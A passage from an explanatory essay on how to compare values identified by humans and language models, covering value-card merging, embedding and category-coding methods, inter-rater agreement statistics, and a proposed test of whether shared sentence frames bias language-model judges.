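- Both people would regard any remaining difference as an oversight that they should correct.

These criteria can separate values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues give three examples of what people may mean by "honesty": qualifying claims to fit the evidence, speaking carefully so that others don't misunderstand, and saying what feels true to oneself even when it is difficult. A comparison of one-word labels would treat all three as identical.

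After the merging, 95 percent of users felt that the merged value represented them well. This is useful evidence because it comes from the people whose values the system merged. But it is unclear how many would also have accepted a nearby card that expressed a different value. Showing some users such a card would provide a null baseline. The figure also doesn't measure how often the system failed to merge cards that expressed the same value.

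### What each method can miss

The main alternatives lose different distinctions.

| Method | How shared form can affect it | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Layout or wording may influence readers | Distinctions that readers don't notice or can't agree on |
| Matching sentences by cosine | It can raise the score of any pair | Negation, and the difference between related values |
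| Coding into a fixed list | It can influence the choice of category | Any distinction within a category |
| A language-model judge | It may influence the judge | Distinctions that the written rule leaves out |

Human labels are usually the best standard for testing the other methods, but people often disagree about values. Kostina and colleagues had six experts independently read transcripts of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. The experts chose the most prominent values from a list of 58, which the researchers then grouped into psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values. Agreement was only 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Deciding whether two short statements match may be easier than interpreting an interview, but a study should still report how well its judges agree.

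Matching sentences works modestly better than embedding whole texts. Qiu and colleagues matched the sentences of two responses in both directions, using the same encoder they used for whole responses. The resulting scores correlated with human ratings of meaning at 0.606, compared with 0.417 for whole-response cosines. This supports splitting value lists into statements before comparing them, although every score still comes from embeddings.

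Runs can be compared without cosine similarity if a coder assigns each statement to a category from a fixed list. Two runs then agree when they contain the same categories, however they word their statements. This method loses some detail. In Schwartz's scheme, for example, honesty and loyalty both belong to benevolence, so a run that replaced one with the other would appear unchanged. The list of 301 values that Nair and Wang used would preserve more distinctions, but it would also have more similar categories for the coder to confuse.

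Coarse lists also produce more agreement by chance. If two runs each choose three of ten categories at random, they share 30 percent of their choices on average. With 58 categories, they share about 5 percent. Chance agreement is higher if a model favors certain categories. All four models that Kostina and colleagues tested chose security much more often than the experts did.

### Whether wording influences language-model judges

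A language model that reads statements seems less likely than an encoder to confuse shared wording with shared meaning. In an experiment by Nikiema and colleagues, GPT-4o was much better than the encoders at detecting negation. But the experiment tested descriptions of programming tasks, and it doesn't rule out a smaller effect of wording on judgments about values.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* offers some indirect evidence of such an effect. For the 5,181 pairs that GPT-5.4 accepted, another language model judged whether the same response satisfied each criterion in the pair. Responses satisfied 81.4 percent of the human criteria and 89.4 percent of the model criteria. Even among the 275 pairs with cosine similarities of at least 0.85, the figures were 89.1 and 93.1 percent.

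Differences in both wording and content may explain the gap. The human criteria often contain requirements that their partners lack. For example, the human criterion about a dog in a dormitory room, mentioned earlier, requires an honest assessment, while its partner requires only that the response consider the dog's welfare and the room's suitability. A judge that treats these two criteria differently may be correctly responding to the extra requirement.

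Judges also disagree. In the paper, three language models judged whether criteria were general enough, and all three agreed on 69.8 percent of them. One model approved 52.1 percent of the human criteria and another 70.1 percent, so the choice of judge can change the result.

The wording of the instructions can also affect agreement. Kostina and colleagues had four models identify values in the same interviews, giving each model several differently worded prompts. Agreement across prompts ranged from an alpha of 0.128 for a small DeepSeek model to 0.548 for Qwen. Some prompts also added background about the interviewee or changed the steps of the task, so phrasing doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

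*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* used a language model to assign metaphors to core ideas. The model couldn't classify 20 percent of the answers to an ordinary prompt, compared with 39 to 45 percent of the answers to prompts that asked for more unusual metaphors. Those answers may have contained stranger ideas, or their style may have made familiar ideas harder to recognize.

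None of these studies directly tests whether a shared sentence frame makes a judge more likely to match two different values. A researcher could test this by writing each pair of values once in the same frame and once in different frames. For example, honesty and loyalty could both follow "This action upholds the value of" in the first version, and loyalty could follow "That choice defends the principle of" in the second. The judge shouldn't see the cosines and preferably shouldn't have written the statements.

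Suppose the judge wrongly matches 4 percent of pairs that express different values when their frames differ, and 12 percent when they share a frame. If the judge reads ten candidates for each value and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match rises from 34 to 72 percent. A judge with that weakness would need edited statements and its own null baseline, just as a cosine threshold does.
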